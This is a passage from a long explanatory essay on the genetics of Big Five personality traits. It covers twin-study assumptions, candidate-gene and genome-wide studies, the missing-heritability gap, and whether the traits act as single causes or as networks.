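Twins may also exaggerate their differences. A girl with an extremely sociable sister may call herself quiet, even though she is livelier than most of her class. Schwaba and colleagues mention such contrast effects as an alternative to non-additive genes, and a small effect would be enough to produce the estimate of D. Suppose the true correlations were .46 for identical twins and .23 for fraternal twins, so that all genetic effects were additive. If contrast lowered the fraternal correlation to .20, the calculation in the worked example would still yield D = .12.

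The correlations between parents and children help distinguish between these explanations. If A were .46, parents and children should correlate at about .23, but the pooled values are .14 and .13. Contrast between twins does not explain these lower values. The age gap between parents and children might, because these studies compare teenagers with middle-aged parents, and the genes that matter for personality at 17 may differ slightly from those that matter at 45.

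Identical twins may also be especially alike for reasons other than genes. They may copy each other, or think of themselves as a pair and answer accordingly. Like non-additive effects, this would raise the correlation between identical twins without changing the one between parents and children, so the family studies cannot rule it out.

*Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) looked for non-additive effects in the DNA of about 7,800 Americans, mostly people who had left high school in Wisconsin in 1957 and their siblings. It measured how much of each person's genome consisted of long stretches in which the copies from mother and father were the same. Such stretches occur when the parents share a distant ancestor, and they expose recessive variants, which have their full effect only in people with two copies. People with more of these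 stretches were slightly less open, agreeable and conscientious, but even the strongest association, with openness, corresponds to less than 0.2 per cent of the variance. The associations with neuroticism and extraversion, the traits for which twin evidence of non-additive effects is strongest, were not significant.

### Do identical twins have more similar environments?

The twin method relies on the equal-environments assumption, which holds that the environment makes identical twins no more alike in the trait than it makes fraternal twins. There is obvious reason to doubt this, since parents may dress identical twins alike and teachers may confuse them. Sallis, Davey Smith and Munafò (2018), in *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, list this assumption among the conditions for a valid estimate, and their correction to the article adds that more similar treatment of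 identical twins could falsely inflate heritability. Falconer's formula doubles the error, so if similar treatment raised the correlation between identical twins by .05, the heritability estimate would rise by .10.

Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, point out that parents may also try to treat identical twins differently from each other, which could lower the heritability estimate. Their main example of how assumptions about twins' environments affect estimates comes from research on IQ. Newton Morton's group in Hawaii first estimated the heritability of IQ at .75 and later at .67. In 1982, using a larger set of family data, they estimated it at .31 and attributed .42 to cultural inheritance. Feldman and Ramachandran attribute the low estimates of this period partly to researchers no longer assuming that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments.

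The same thing is less likely to have happened with personality. Young children resemble their adoptive siblings in IQ, but a shared home has little effect on personality, so wearing the same clothes is unlikely to have a large one. And if parents passed on personality by example, their children should resemble them more than they do. This argument doesn't cover influences outside the home, where friends and strangers may respond to identical twins in much the same way because the twins look the same.

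Twins who grew up apart provide a more direct test. If identical twins were alike because they were treated similarly at home, separated pairs should be much less alike, but they correlate at .45, almost as highly as pairs raised together. This kind of evidence is excellent but scarce, and the figure comes from three studies with 177 identical pairs in all. The British and American studies found correlations of .56 and .52, but the largest study, from Sweden, found only .28. The pooled value could plausibly lie anywhere from .27 to .62. Feldman and Ramachandran add that separated twins often grow up in similar surroundings, for instance with two branches of the same family.

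The evidence makes it unlikely that unequal environments account for most of the heritability of personality. It doesn't exclude a bias of several percentage points, which would be enough to explain much of D.

Researchers who use Falconer's formula also assume that people do not choose partners who resemble them. If people did, fraternal twins would share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formula would underestimate heritability. This hardly matters for personality, because Schwaba and colleagues find that partners are only slightly alike, with openness as a partial exception.

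### Who does the rating

Measurement error makes identical twins look less alike than they are, and the model includes this error in E. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of .80, so a fifth of the variance in scores is error. The identical-twin correlation of .46 in the worked example would then correspond to .46 ÷ .80, or about .58, on the trait itself. This correction would raise the estimate of broad-sense heritability from 46 to 58 per cent.

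Self-reports also reflect how people see themselves. Two sisters who are equally tidy may give different answers because one of them has higher standards. Friends who rate them also make mistakes, but these are unlikely to be the same as the sisters' own. Researchers can therefore collect both self-reports and peer reports and analyse only what they have in common. Schwaba and colleagues note that heritability seems to be higher when researchers combine reports from several people in this way. Vukasović and Bratko's averages come entirely from self-reports, so they may be too low.

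Peer reports also offer some protection against contrast effects. If a different friend rates each twin, neither friend is likely to rate one twin by comparing her with the other. The protection is weaker if the friends know both twins, as they usually do.

This matters for Five-Factor Theory, because McCrae and Costa deny that life experience changes traits. An E of .54 is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Part of E is error, perhaps .20 in the example, and Sallis and colleagues point out that it also includes mutations in body cells and other random biological events. The experiences researchers have measured explain so little of the rest that Bratko and colleagues speak of "missing environmentality". Twin studies do not establish that experience changes traits, but they are consistent with a substantial effect.

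### What a heritability of 40 per cent means

A heritability of 40 per cent for shyness means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in shyness within a population. It does not mean that 40 per cent of one woman's shyness comes from her genes and 60 per cent from her life, because her genes and surroundings worked together at every stage and their effects on her can't be separated. Since heritability describes differences between people, genes that everyone shares contribute nothing to it. For example, human beings have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero because most people with fewer than two have had an accident or an illness.

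Heritability also depends on the environment. Suppose genetic differences contribute 40 units of variance to a trait and everything else contributes 60, so heritability is 40 per cent. If people's circumstances then became more alike, and the 60 units fell to 20, heritability would rise to 40 ÷ 60, or 67 per cent, with no change in anyone's DNA. Feldman and Ramachandran cite a review that concluded that the heritability of cognitive ability is lower among poor children and young adults in the United States than among richer ones. Heritability changes with age too. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 40 per cent in childhood to more than 60 per cent in adulthood, according to Plomin, whereas Schwaba and colleagues report that the heritability of personality falls as people get older.

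A highly heritable trait can still respond to the environment. Estimates of the heritability of height are as high as 90 per cent, but average height rose in many countries during the twentieth century as children ate better and had fewer diseases. Most people in a generation may grow taller while the differences among them remain largely genetic. Similarly, a change in how a society raises its children could make nearly everyone more open to experience without altering the heritability of openness. This is compatible with what McCrae and his colleagues found among Chinese students in Canada.

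Even the variance that twin studies attribute to genes may depend on experience. Someone whose genes incline her to seek excitement may choose friends who take risks and encourage her to take more. Her identical twin is likely to choose similar friends for the same reason, so the twin model counts the friends' influence as genetic. Schwaba and colleagues explain that this happens whenever genes lead people into different environments outside the family. It also happens when genes have a stronger effect in some homes than in others, for example if excitement-seeking teenagers get into more trouble when their parents are permissive.

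A heritability estimate does not show how genes affect a trait. If adults smiled more at pretty children, and these children grew up more sociable as a result, sociability would be heritable even if the genes concerned affected only the face, because identical twins look alike and would receive similar smiles. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer calls a purely statistical association between a trait and genetic differences a "weak genetic explanation". Feldman and Ramachandran report that he expects this of practically every human trait, but denies it implies that there are "genetic mechanisms for scientists to discover".

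## What DNA studies have found

Twin studies estimate genetic effects from how closely relatives resemble each other, without examining anyone's DNA. Since the 1990s researchers have also looked for the specific DNA differences that affect personality. Their first method mostly produced findings that others could not repeat. The method that replaced it is much more reliable, but it attributes far less of the variation in personality to genes than twin studies do.

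### Candidate genes

At first, researchers usually picked a candidate gene, one whose function suggested it might affect personality, and checked whether people with different versions of it had different personalities. The serotonin transporter gene was an obvious choice because many drugs for depression and anxiety act on the protein it encodes, which removes serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells. The DNA that regulates the gene comes in a long and a short version, and cells with the short version make less of the protein. *Association of anxiety-related traits with a polymorphism in the serotonin transporter gene* (Lesch et al., 1996) reported that this single difference accounted for 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in anxiety-related traits among 505 people.

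The result fit the theory of temperament that Robert Cloninger proposed in 1987, in which novelty seeking depends mainly on dopamine, harm avoidance on serotonin and reward dependence on norepinephrine. Harm avoidance is similar to neuroticism, and other researchers had linked novelty seeking to a gene for a dopamine receptor, so two of the three dimensions now seemed to be linked to genes that affect the neurotransmitters Cloninger had predicted.

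Neither link held up well. In *Do the dimensions of the temperament and character inventory map a simple genetic architecture?*, Herbst, Zonderman and colleagues (2000), including McCrae and Costa, pointed out that many studies had failed to reproduce the links. For neuroticism, the results seemed to depend on the questionnaire, since some studies using McCrae and Costa's inventory found an association but studies using other scales did not. *Variants of the serotonin transporter gene and NEO-PI-R Neuroticism* (2009) reports that scores on that inventory showed no association with the gene in 3,913 Sardinians, a sample several times as large as earlier ones, or in 548 Americans.

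Willis-Owen, Turri and colleagues (2005) list the explanations that researchers had offered for the inconsistent results, including small samples and differences in age, sex and ethnicity. Small samples now look like the main problem. Some psychologists still study the gene, although Felten, Plieger and Reuter (2023), in *Predicting anxiety-related personality traits by means of serotonergic VNTR variants*, acknowledge that pooled effects are small and results inconsistent. Cloninger has also changed his account, and in *The complex genetics and biology of human temperament* (Cloninger, Cloninger and colleagues, 2019) he attributes temperament to more than 700 genes involved in learning and memory.

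### Searching the whole genome

A genome-wide association study doesn't require anyone to guess which genes matter. It tests millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs. Most of these are single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, where some people have one chemical "letter" and others have another. Everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA (leaving aside the sex chromosomes), so a person can carry a given letter zero, one or two times. For each SNP, the researchers fit an equation such as

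y = a + βx + controls + e

Here y is a person's extraversion score and x is the number of copies of the letter. β is the estimated change in the score with each extra copy. The controls usually include age, sex and several measures of ancestry, and e is everything else.

If geneticists tested 10 million SNPs at the conventional cutoff of p < .05, about 500,000 would pass by chance even if none had any effect. They therefore require p < 0.00000005, which at most one of the 10 million would be likely to pass by chance.

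An association that passes still doesn't identify a cause. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so neighbouring SNPs tend to occur together, and a SNP with no effect can be associated with a trait because it sits near one that has an effect. Researchers report the SNP with the strongest association in each cluster as the "lead variant", which marks a region that may contain several genes or none.

The strict cutoff requires very large samples. Gupta, Galimberti and Liu (2024), in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, report that a 2010 study of all five traits in 17,375 adults found only three variants, two for openness and one for conscientiousness. A later study of extraversion found none in 63,030 people. Gupta and colleagues combined data on up to 682,688 people, many of them American veterans, and found 208 regions for neuroticism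 but only 26 for the other four traits together.

### Adding up effects too small to find

Variants that miss the cutoff may still affect a trait collectively. SNP heritability is the share of the differences in a trait that all the measured common variants together account for, even if no one can identify which ones are responsible.

One way to estimate it uses strangers. Any two unrelated people share slightly more or slightly fewer variants than average, and if those variants affect a trait, pairs who share more should be slightly more alike. For standardised scores, the expected resemblance between persons i and k is

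cov(yᵢ, yₖ) = h² × Aᵢₖ

where h² is the SNP heritability and A is the pair's genetic relatedness, calculated from their SNPs and close to zero for strangers. With a SNP heritability of 10 per cent, two strangers whose relatedness is .02 should have an expected correlation of only .002. Nobody could see this in one pair, but 5,000 people form 12.5 million pairs.

This method gives imprecise estimates even with thousands of people. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, used it on about 4,900 British people born in the same week of 1958. Their heritability estimates ranged from almost zero for agreeableness to 21 per cent for openness, with neuroticism at 15 per cent. Each estimate had a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the true value could be about 10 per cent for all five traits.

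The largest studies often use another method, linkage disequilibrium score regression, which needs only the results for each SNP and not anyone's individual data. A SNP that is correlated with many neighbours picks up the effects of all of them, so its test statistic should on average be larger:

expected χ² = 1 + N × h² × ℓ / M

Here N is the number of people, M the number of SNPs, and ℓ the sum of the SNP's squared correlations with the SNPs around it. Researchers fit a line to the results for all SNPs and calculate h² from its slope. Differences in ancestry that the controls don't remove tend to inflate every statistic by a similar amount, which raises the line's intercept above 1 without making the line steeper.

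A polygenic index turns the same results into a prediction for one person. It is a weighted sum:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is again a number of copies, and each weight comes from the estimated effect of that variant. Suppose three variants have weights of .009, −.006 and .004. Someone with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third has an index of .018 + 0 + .004 = .022. A real index covers very many variants, and researchers adjust the weights to avoid counting the same effect twice through neighbouring SNPs. They must also take the weights from one group of people and test the predictions in another, because the weights partly fit chance features of the first group.

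### The 2026 study of a million people

The largest study of this kind combines 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each trait. Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues released it as a preprint, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, in May 2025. The final version, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. It reports 1,260 lead variants (the preprint reported 1,257), of which 824 are new. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality traits* calls these variants "genes", but they are markers in the sense explained above.

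The figures in this table come from the preprint. The last column squares its average coefficients for predicting each trait in five separate groups.

| Trait | People | Lead variants | SNP heritability | SNP heritability with error-free measurement | Variance the polygenic index predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 662,617 | 258 | 9.3% | 16.2% | 3.6% |
| Agreeableness | 611,037 | 39 | 4.8% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
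| Conscientiousness | 641,167 | 131 | 7.1% | 11.0% | 2.6% |
| Neuroticism | 1,136,711 | 703 | 8.3% | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| Openness | 611,985 | 126 | 7.4% | 14.5% | 2.9% |

The published abstract gives the same range for SNP heritability, 4.8 to 9.3 per cent. These estimates count only effects that are consistent across the groups of participants. When Schwaba and colleagues estimated heritability in each group separately and averaged the results, they obtained 7.4 to 10.6 per cent.

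They also found that questionnaires whose items agreed better with one another gave higher estimates, as expected if random error hides some of the genetic differences. In the preprint, they extended this relationship to an imaginary questionnaire with no error, which produced the range of 10.5 to 16.2 per cent. The published abstract instead gives 9.3 to 13.3 per cent for questionnaires of typical reliability. This range is a better guide to what an ordinary good questionnaire would show, since all real questionnaires have some error.

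Each variant has a tiny effect. For extraversion, the median lead variant changes a person's score by 0.009 standard deviations per copy, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. If both versions of the variant are equally common, it accounts for about 0.004 per cent of the variance, less than one 700th of what Lesch and colleagues reported for the serotonin transporter. A sample of 505 people can reliably detect only effects that account for about 1.5 per cent of the variance or more, so the early studies had almost no chance of finding variants like these, and most of their positive results were probably flukes. Schwaba and colleagues estimate that the equivalent of about 16,000 independent variants contribute to each trait. They also found little evidence that genes related to serotonin and dopamine have a special role.

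Most of the associations hold across different groups of people. A genetic correlation of 1 between two groups would mean that the variants have the same relative effects in both. The average correlation was .86 across Western regions, .80 across age groups and .89 across questionnaires. In Estonia, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them was .84, so the variants affect more than how people like to describe themselves. Agreeableness was less consistent, at .65 across regions and .68 across questionnaires, which may partly explain why its estimated heritability was the lowest.

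There is much less evidence for people outside this largely European population. At most 48,110 participants had African-like genomes. An index built from European data predicted extraversion in both African American samples where the researchers tested it, and neuroticism in one. However, they expected it to predict less well in these samples because patterns of correlation between SNPs differ with ancestry.

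The polygenic indices are of little use for judging an individual. People at the 84th percentile of the extraversion index would on average be at about the 58th percentile of extraversion, but they would vary nearly as much as the whole population. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Genetic variants linked to human personality have been identified*, Juan Ordoñana of the University of Murcia considers the indices valuable for research but of little practical relevance. Larger samples should make the indices more accurate, up to a limit set by SNP heritability.

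### Separating genes from family background

A variant can be associated with a trait without affecting it. If people in the north of a country are reserved for cultural reasons and happen to carry a certain variant more often, that variant will be associated with introversion. Parents can create a similar problem because they provide both the genes and the home. A variant that makes parents more educated may be associated with their children's success at school partly because educated parents buy more books. If people choose partners who resemble them, variants that affect the same trait start to occur together, so the association measured for each variant includes some of the others' effects.

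Comparisons within families avoid most of this. Each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so chance alone determines how the DNA of two full siblings differs. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (2025) studied 34 characteristics this way and found that factors other than a person's own genes contributed substantially to the associations for 27 of them.

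Schwaba and colleagues first tested their indices on fraternal twins, 2,956 pairs in the Netherlands and 4,751 in Britain. The indices predicted differences between twins as well as they predicted differences in the general population. The effect within pairs averaged 100.9 per cent of the effect in the population. It should have been smaller if the indices had partly measured family background. Earlier studies had found that the effect dropped to about 60 per cent for educational attainment and about 80 per cent for cognitive ability.

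The second test used 34,506 Icelanders and their parents. Variants that a parent did not pass on can affect the child only through the environment, so any association between them and the child's personality would suggest an effect of upbringing. Inherited variants accounted for 96 per cent of the prediction across the five traits, compared with 75 per cent for educational attainment.

The researchers also ran a separate genome-wide study within families, with 31,544 to 50,725 people per trait. SNP heritability was between 7.6 and 13.4 per cent, about as high as in the general population. Earlier studies of education, depression and household income had found that it was at least halved within families. The personality genes of couples in recent generations also seem to have been almost uncorrelated, at an estimated .01 to .04, compared with .37 for education.

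There were exceptions:

- For conscientiousness, the variants that parents did not pass on accounted for about 8 per cent of the prediction.
- For openness, SNP heritability fell from 19.4 per cent in the population to 13.4 per cent within families, mainly because of an unusually high estimate from Estonia.
- For neuroticism and agreeableness, the genetic correlations between the population results and the family results were .75 and .79, significantly below 1.

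These exceptions are all too small to suggest that family background produced most of the associations. But the within-family study was small for the field, with standard errors of up to about 3 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a modest bias.

The tests would detect parental influence that goes along with the parents' own genetic variants linked to personality, as when anxious parents make their children anxious, but not the effect of a parent's death or of a method of upbringing unrelated to those variants. Michel Nivard, who helped lead the research, therefore went a little too far when he told Live Science that it basically rules out "any straightforward, simple social processes" by which parents directly influence personality.

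Geneticists call the effects that remain after these tests "direct", meaning that they start with the person's own DNA, not a relative's. They include effects that don't act directly on the brain, as when genes make a child sociable only by giving her a face that adults smile at. The results therefore support McCrae and Costa's claim that parents matter little, but they don't show that traits develop independently of other experience.

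### The gap between twins and DNA

Twin studies put the heritability of personality at 40 to 50 per cent, but common genetic variants account for less than 10 per cent of the variation. Researchers have more evidence about this gap for neuroticism than for any other personality trait, because it is the only Big Five trait among the 34 characteristics that Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concentrated on in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*. They analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and compared the results with estimates from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same study.

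| Evidence on neuroticism | Genetic effects counted | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Twins (van den Berg and colleagues) | All | 48% |
| The same twins | Additive only | 27% |
| Relatives in the UK Biobank (Wainschtein and colleagues) | Additive only | 21.2% |
| Whole genomes in the UK Biobank (Wainschtein and colleagues) | Additive, from common and most rare variants | 18.5% |
| Common variants in 46 groups (Schwaba and colleagues) | Additive, from common variants | 8.3% |

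**Rare variants.** Ordinary genome-wide studies largely miss variants that occur in fewer than 1 per cent of gene copies. *Open problems in human trait genetics* explains that natural selection tends to keep variants with strong effects rare. Rare variants could therefore matter more than their low frequency suggests. Wainschtein and colleagues included variants down to a frequency of one in 10,000. On average, rare variants accounted for 20 per cent of the heritability the team had estimated from relatives, and common variants for 68 per cent. For neuroticism, the heritability estimate from whole genomes was so close to the estimate from relatives that chance could explain the difference.

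Rare variants explain only part of the gap between 18.5 and 8.3 per cent. Their share of the whole-genome estimate was highest for education, at 43 per cent. If their share were that high for neuroticism, common variants would still account for more than 10 per cent of the variance. Differences in questionnaires and statistical methods may explain the rest of the gap. Even rarer variants seem to add little for most characteristics, though the methods for measuring their effects are not yet reliable.

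Whole-genome data therefore account for nearly all of the resemblance between relatives other than twins, but the heritability estimate from those relatives is less than half the estimate from twins.

**Non-additive effects.** SNP heritability leaves out effects that depend on combinations of variants. When the twin estimate for neuroticism also leaves them out, it is 27 per cent, not far from the 21.2 per cent in the UK Biobank, given a standard error of 3.4 points. Doubling the correlations between parents and children for personality in general gives a similar additive heritability of 26 to 28 per cent.

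The numbers therefore agree quite well if the non-additive effects are real, but direct evidence for those effects is weak. Fieder and Huber looked for one kind, the effects of recessive variants, and found nothing significant for neuroticism or extraversion.

Measurement error lowers both twin and DNA estimates. Correcting for it widens the gap, because the correction that raises a twin estimate from 46 to 58 per cent raises a SNP heritability of 9 per cent only to about 11. The preprint's error-free figures are therefore not comparable with ordinary twin estimates, which include error. Measurement error can explain part of the gap only to the extent that the DNA studies used worse questionnaires than the twin studies, and the published figure of 9.3 to 13.3 per cent for typical instruments suggests that this part is small.

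**Inflated twin estimates.** Nivard suggests that twins may rate themselves as similar for reasons unrelated to genes. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, an essay on the statistical genetics blog The Infinitesimal, goes further, arguing that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold. It compares three DNA-based methods, each applied to a different set of characteristics. Each gives an average heritability of about 30 per cent, whereas twin studies of similar characteristics give 50 to 60 per cent.

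Sibling regression, one of the three methods, measures whether siblings who share more DNA are also more alike. Siblings share half their DNA on average, but the amount varies slightly by chance from pair to pair. This method includes many non-additive effects, while another of the three excludes most of them. Since the two methods gave nearly the same average, the author concludes that non-additive effects are usually unimportant.

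This is good evidence about the average characteristic in those studies, but few of the characteristics were psychological, and averages can hide exceptions. For body mass index, for example, sibling regression gave heritability estimates of 39 to 55 per cent, while the methods that exclude most non-additive effects gave 29 to 34 per cent. Personality could be another exception. The small studies of identical twins who grew up apart are also evidence against a large bias from how parents treat twins. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* that partisans on both sides think the whole-genome study settles the matter in their favour.

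For personality, the main uncertainty is why identical twins are so much more alike than the similarity between other relatives would predict. Sibling regression could help explain this. If the non-additive genetic effects are real and mostly involve the two copies of a single gene, the method should estimate the heritability of neuroticism at close to 48 per cent. If the extra similarity has non-genetic causes, the estimate should be closer to 21 per cent. The study would have to be very large, because even with about 80,000 pairs of siblings, an estimate for education had a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

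## Whether heritability shows that a trait is a single inner cause

Twin and DNA studies both show that genetic differences contribute to all five traits. McCrae and Costa count this as support for their claim that each trait is a basic tendency inside the person. But genes can affect a score even if no single thing in the person corresponds to that score, as research on divorce illustrates.

### Divorce is heritable too

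Identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in whether they divorce, so divorce is heritable in the same sense as extraversion. Turkheimer (2024), in *Nature–Nurture and the Possibility of Human Science*, accepts this but denies that there are "divorce genes".

Marriages fail for many reasons. One person marries too young, another drinks, and a third finds leaving easier than most people do. Genes may have some effect on each of these, and different genes may matter in each case. A passage from Turkheimer's book, included in the interview *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, explains how such effects add up. People who are more alike across all the relevant genes tend to live more similar lives, so they are more likely to have the same outcome.

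Turkheimer (1998) argued in *Heritability and biological explanation* that all behaviour that varies between people is partly heritable. If that is right, heritability cannot show that extraversion is a biological unit, because the same reasoning would imply that divorce is a biological unit too.

Turkheimer (2016) compares weak genetic explanation, which is talk of "genetic influence" on behaviour without a known mechanism, to a study of American cities. Cities with similar populations tend to have similar crime rates, so one could call this "demographic influence" on crime without knowing how it works. A strong genetic explanation traces a difference between people to a specific genetic mechanism. In Huntington's disease, for example, dementia and involuntary movements occur together because a mutation in one gene causes both. A strong explanation could involve many genes, provided that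 researchers could list them and follow their effects through the nervous system to behaviour. Turkheimer thinks that if anyone found such a mechanism for divorce, people would have to start seeing divorce as something like a disease or a compulsion. He leaves open where extraversion belongs on the scale from Huntington's disease to divorce.

He also expected genome-wide studies to find many tiny associations that depended on context and never added up to a theory. The associations have depended on context less than he expected. Of the 246 lead variants that Gupta and colleagues reported, 207 were in regions that were significant again in the 2025 preprint by Schwaba and colleagues, although the two samples partly overlapped. Most associations also held across countries and age groups. But nobody has yet used them to explain how a person becomes extraverted.

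### The same five factors in genes and environments

Behaviour geneticists hoped to get closer to a mechanism by studying how genetic effects are organised. If people's characteristics grouped differently by genetic influence than by behaviour, the genetic grouping might point to causes that questionnaires do not reveal. In 1990 Andrew Heath and Nicholas Martin analysed Eysenck's psychoticism scale in 2,903 pairs of twins and found two genetic factors where Eysenck had assumed a single trait. Briley and Tucker-Drob (*Broad Bandwidth or High Fidelity?*, 2012) find this unsurprising in hindsight, because later research showed that psychoticism mixes low agreeableness with low conscientiousness.

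The same approach has revealed less about the Big Five. McCrae and colleagues (2001) factor-analysed the genetic part of the correlations between facets, the narrower traits that make up each of the Big Five. They found five genetic factors, which Briley and Tucker-Drob consider only roughly similar to the usual five. Yamagata and colleagues (2006) pointed out that the 2001 study had estimated the genetic part by simple subtraction, which could have added noise. Using a more precise method, they found that both the genetic and the environmental correlations produced factors very similar to the usual five.

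Turkheimer, Pettersson and Horn generalise from results like these to what they call the phenotypic null hypothesis, that genetic variance mostly has the same structure as the observable characteristics. A genetic correlation between sociability and assertiveness adds little to the fact that sociable people tend to be assertive, whereas the gene for Huntington's disease explains why two otherwise unrelated symptoms occur together. Turkheimer quotes John Loehlin and Nicholas Martin's 2013 conclusion that the structure of personality "is inherent in the evolved phenotype" and does not come directly from either genes or environments.

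Five-Factor Theory predicts the five genetic factors but not the environmental ones. If life experience affects only habits and attitudes, there is no obvious reason why it should produce the same five factors as genes do. McCrae and his colleagues called this the "puzzle of parallel structure". One solution they considered is that the environmental factors are partly an artefact. The environmental component in twin models includes errors in people's answers, and people who share a stereotype about which qualities go together will make errors that follow the stereotype.

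### Common and independent pathways

Finding five genetic factors does not show that genes act through five traits. Twin researchers have a stricter test, which compares two models of how genes and environments affect a group of related facets. Leaving out the shared environment, the common-pathway model is

xⱼ = λⱼL + sⱼ, where L = aG + eE

and the independent-pathway model is

xⱼ = aⱼG + eⱼE + sⱼ

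Here xⱼ is a person's score on facet j, G and E are the person's standing on a genetic and an environmental factor, and sⱼ is everything specific to that facet, some of which may be genetic. In the common-pathway model, G and E can affect several facets only by changing L, the latent trait. Their effects on facet j are λⱼa and λⱼe, so their ratio is a/e for every facet. The independent-pathway model lets G and E act on each facet separately, in any ratio.

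Suppose that three facets of extraversion have genetic loadings of .6, .6 and .3 and environmental loadings of .3, .3 and .6. The correlation between any two facets is then the product of their genetic loadings plus the product of their environmental ones:

| Facets | Genetic part | Environmental part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability and cheerfulness | .36 | .09 | .45 |
| Sociability and assertiveness | .18 | .18 | .36 |
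| Cheerfulness and assertiveness | .18 | .18 | .36 |

No single latent trait could have produced these numbers. Genes account for 80 per cent of the first correlation and half of the other two, whereas a common pathway would make the proportion equal for all three. Ordinary factor analysis misses this because it uses only the last column, which a single factor with loadings of .67, .67 and .54 reproduces almost exactly.

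Researchers can separate the two parts by comparing twins. In this example, one twin's sociability would correlate with the other twin's cheerfulness at .36 in identical pairs and .18 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives the genetic part, .36. The same method gives the heritability of a single trait when both twins are measured on that trait.

### How the Big Five do on the test

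Franić and colleagues ran this test on single questionnaire items in *The big five personality traits* (2014), using answers from 7,900 Dutch twins. They reasoned that if the Big Five are real entities, all genetic and environmental effects that items share should pass through them. The genetic and environmental effects each formed five factors, but their loadings were not proportional to each other, as they would have to be under the common-pathway model.

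Briley and Tucker-Drob used 16 facets in place of items. Their data came from 490 identical and 317 fraternal twin pairs in Loehlin and Nichols's 1976 study. The common-pathway model fitted worse than the independent-pathway model for three of the Big Five. They also summarise two earlier studies. Jang and colleagues (2002) needed two genetic factors rather than one for each trait. Johnson and Krueger (2004) found that a simple hierarchy was adequate for extraversion and neuroticism but not for the other three traits.

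The facets also differed in how much of their genetic variance they shared with others in the same group. Briley and Tucker-Drob estimated that social confidence shared 96 per cent of its genetic variance with the other facets of extraversion, while gregariousness shared 40 per cent. Humility shared only 9 per cent with the other facets of agreeableness. These estimates are imprecise. The questionnaire also dated from long before the Big Five, and one of its openness facets, adventurousness, was more closely related to low agreeableness than to openness. This mismatch could explain part of the poor fit, but not the similar result from Franić and colleagues, who used one of McCrae and Costa's own questionnaires.

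Five-Factor Theory can explain genetic effects on single facets because it treats facets as narrower traits under the broad ones. The lack of proportionality is harder to explain. If agreeableness is one basic tendency that affects everything an agreeable person does, anything that changes it should affect its facets in the same proportions.

One response is to look for single causes at a level below the Big Five. DeYoung's *The neuromodulator of exploration* links the two genetic factors that Jang and colleagues found for each trait to a later, non-genetic analysis of 15 facet scales per trait. That analysis also found exactly two factors for each trait, which DeYoung and colleagues call "aspects". On this reading, the test fails because it skips a level of the hierarchy. That may be right, but each aspect would have to pass the same test before anyone could call it a single cause.

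The preprint by Schwaba and colleagues includes a test that the Big Five pass more easily, because it compares whole questionnaires. If a genetic variant affects extraversion itself, its effects on different extraversion questionnaires should be proportional to how well each one reflects what they all measure. Only one region of the genome clearly departed from this pattern, and it was associated with both higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. The researchers concluded that genetic effects plausibly act on factors common to the questionnaires. This is good evidence that the questionnaires measure the same thing, but not that it is a single cause. Extraversion questionnaires generally ask about both sociability and assertiveness, so a variant that affected only sociability would raise the score on all of them.

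The same preprint found that 82 per cent of the significant regions were associated with only one of the five traits. These regions may still affect the other traits, because a variant can affect a trait and miss the strict cutoff. The groups of genes most strongly involved were also similar for all five traits, so the 82 per cent figure does not show that each trait has its own set of genes.

Even a perfect fit to the common-pathway model would leave open what happens inside each person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that it makes little sense to use such models without assuming that the latent variable is real, but that the models have almost nothing to do with what happens inside one person. Suppose that 70 per cent of people at a certain level of intelligence solve an arithmetic problem. Each of them may have a 70 per cent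 chance of solving it, or seven in ten may be certain to solve it and the rest certain to fail. The model fits equally well in both cases.

### Traits as networks

If no single variable causes the items to correlate, something else must. In 2012 Angélique Cramer and colleagues proposed that the items affect one another, and that a trait is a cluster of habits, feelings and thoughts that sustain each other. For example, a woman who enjoys company accepts more invitations, gets to know more people, becomes more at ease with strangers and so enjoys company more. On this account, "extraverted" describes the whole cluster rather than a separate cause of it.

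A network would also help explain why genetic and environmental effects have a parallel structure. If enjoying company makes people go to more parties, anything that increases the enjoyment, whether a gene or a lively group of friends, will also increase the party-going. Genetic and environmental effects will therefore tend to spread along the same links and produce similar factors. But the effects need not be exactly proportional, because genes and environments may act on different parts of the network. A gene might mainly affect enjoyment, while living in a city centre might mainly affect the number of invitations. The twin studies found this combination of similar factors and unequal proportions, but they did not test the network account directly, and several separate causes for each trait could produce the same combination.

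The preprint *The Big Five Personality Traits Are Composites Rather Than Common Causes* argues that the usual models are implausible, which is a stronger claim than that the network account is possible. Its reasons are that the items directly affect one another and that the Big Five do not correspond to five biological, environmental or mental entities.

Some correlations are hard to explain this way. Mõttus (2016), in *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*, cites Guillaume-Hanes and colleagues as trait realists. They give the example of people who drive carefully and avoid binge drinking. Neither habit seems likely to cause the other, so the researchers attribute both to conscientiousness. A defender of networks could add a link, such as worry about accidents, which might make people both slow down and drink less. Worry would then be a common cause of the two habits,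 though a narrower one than conscientiousness.

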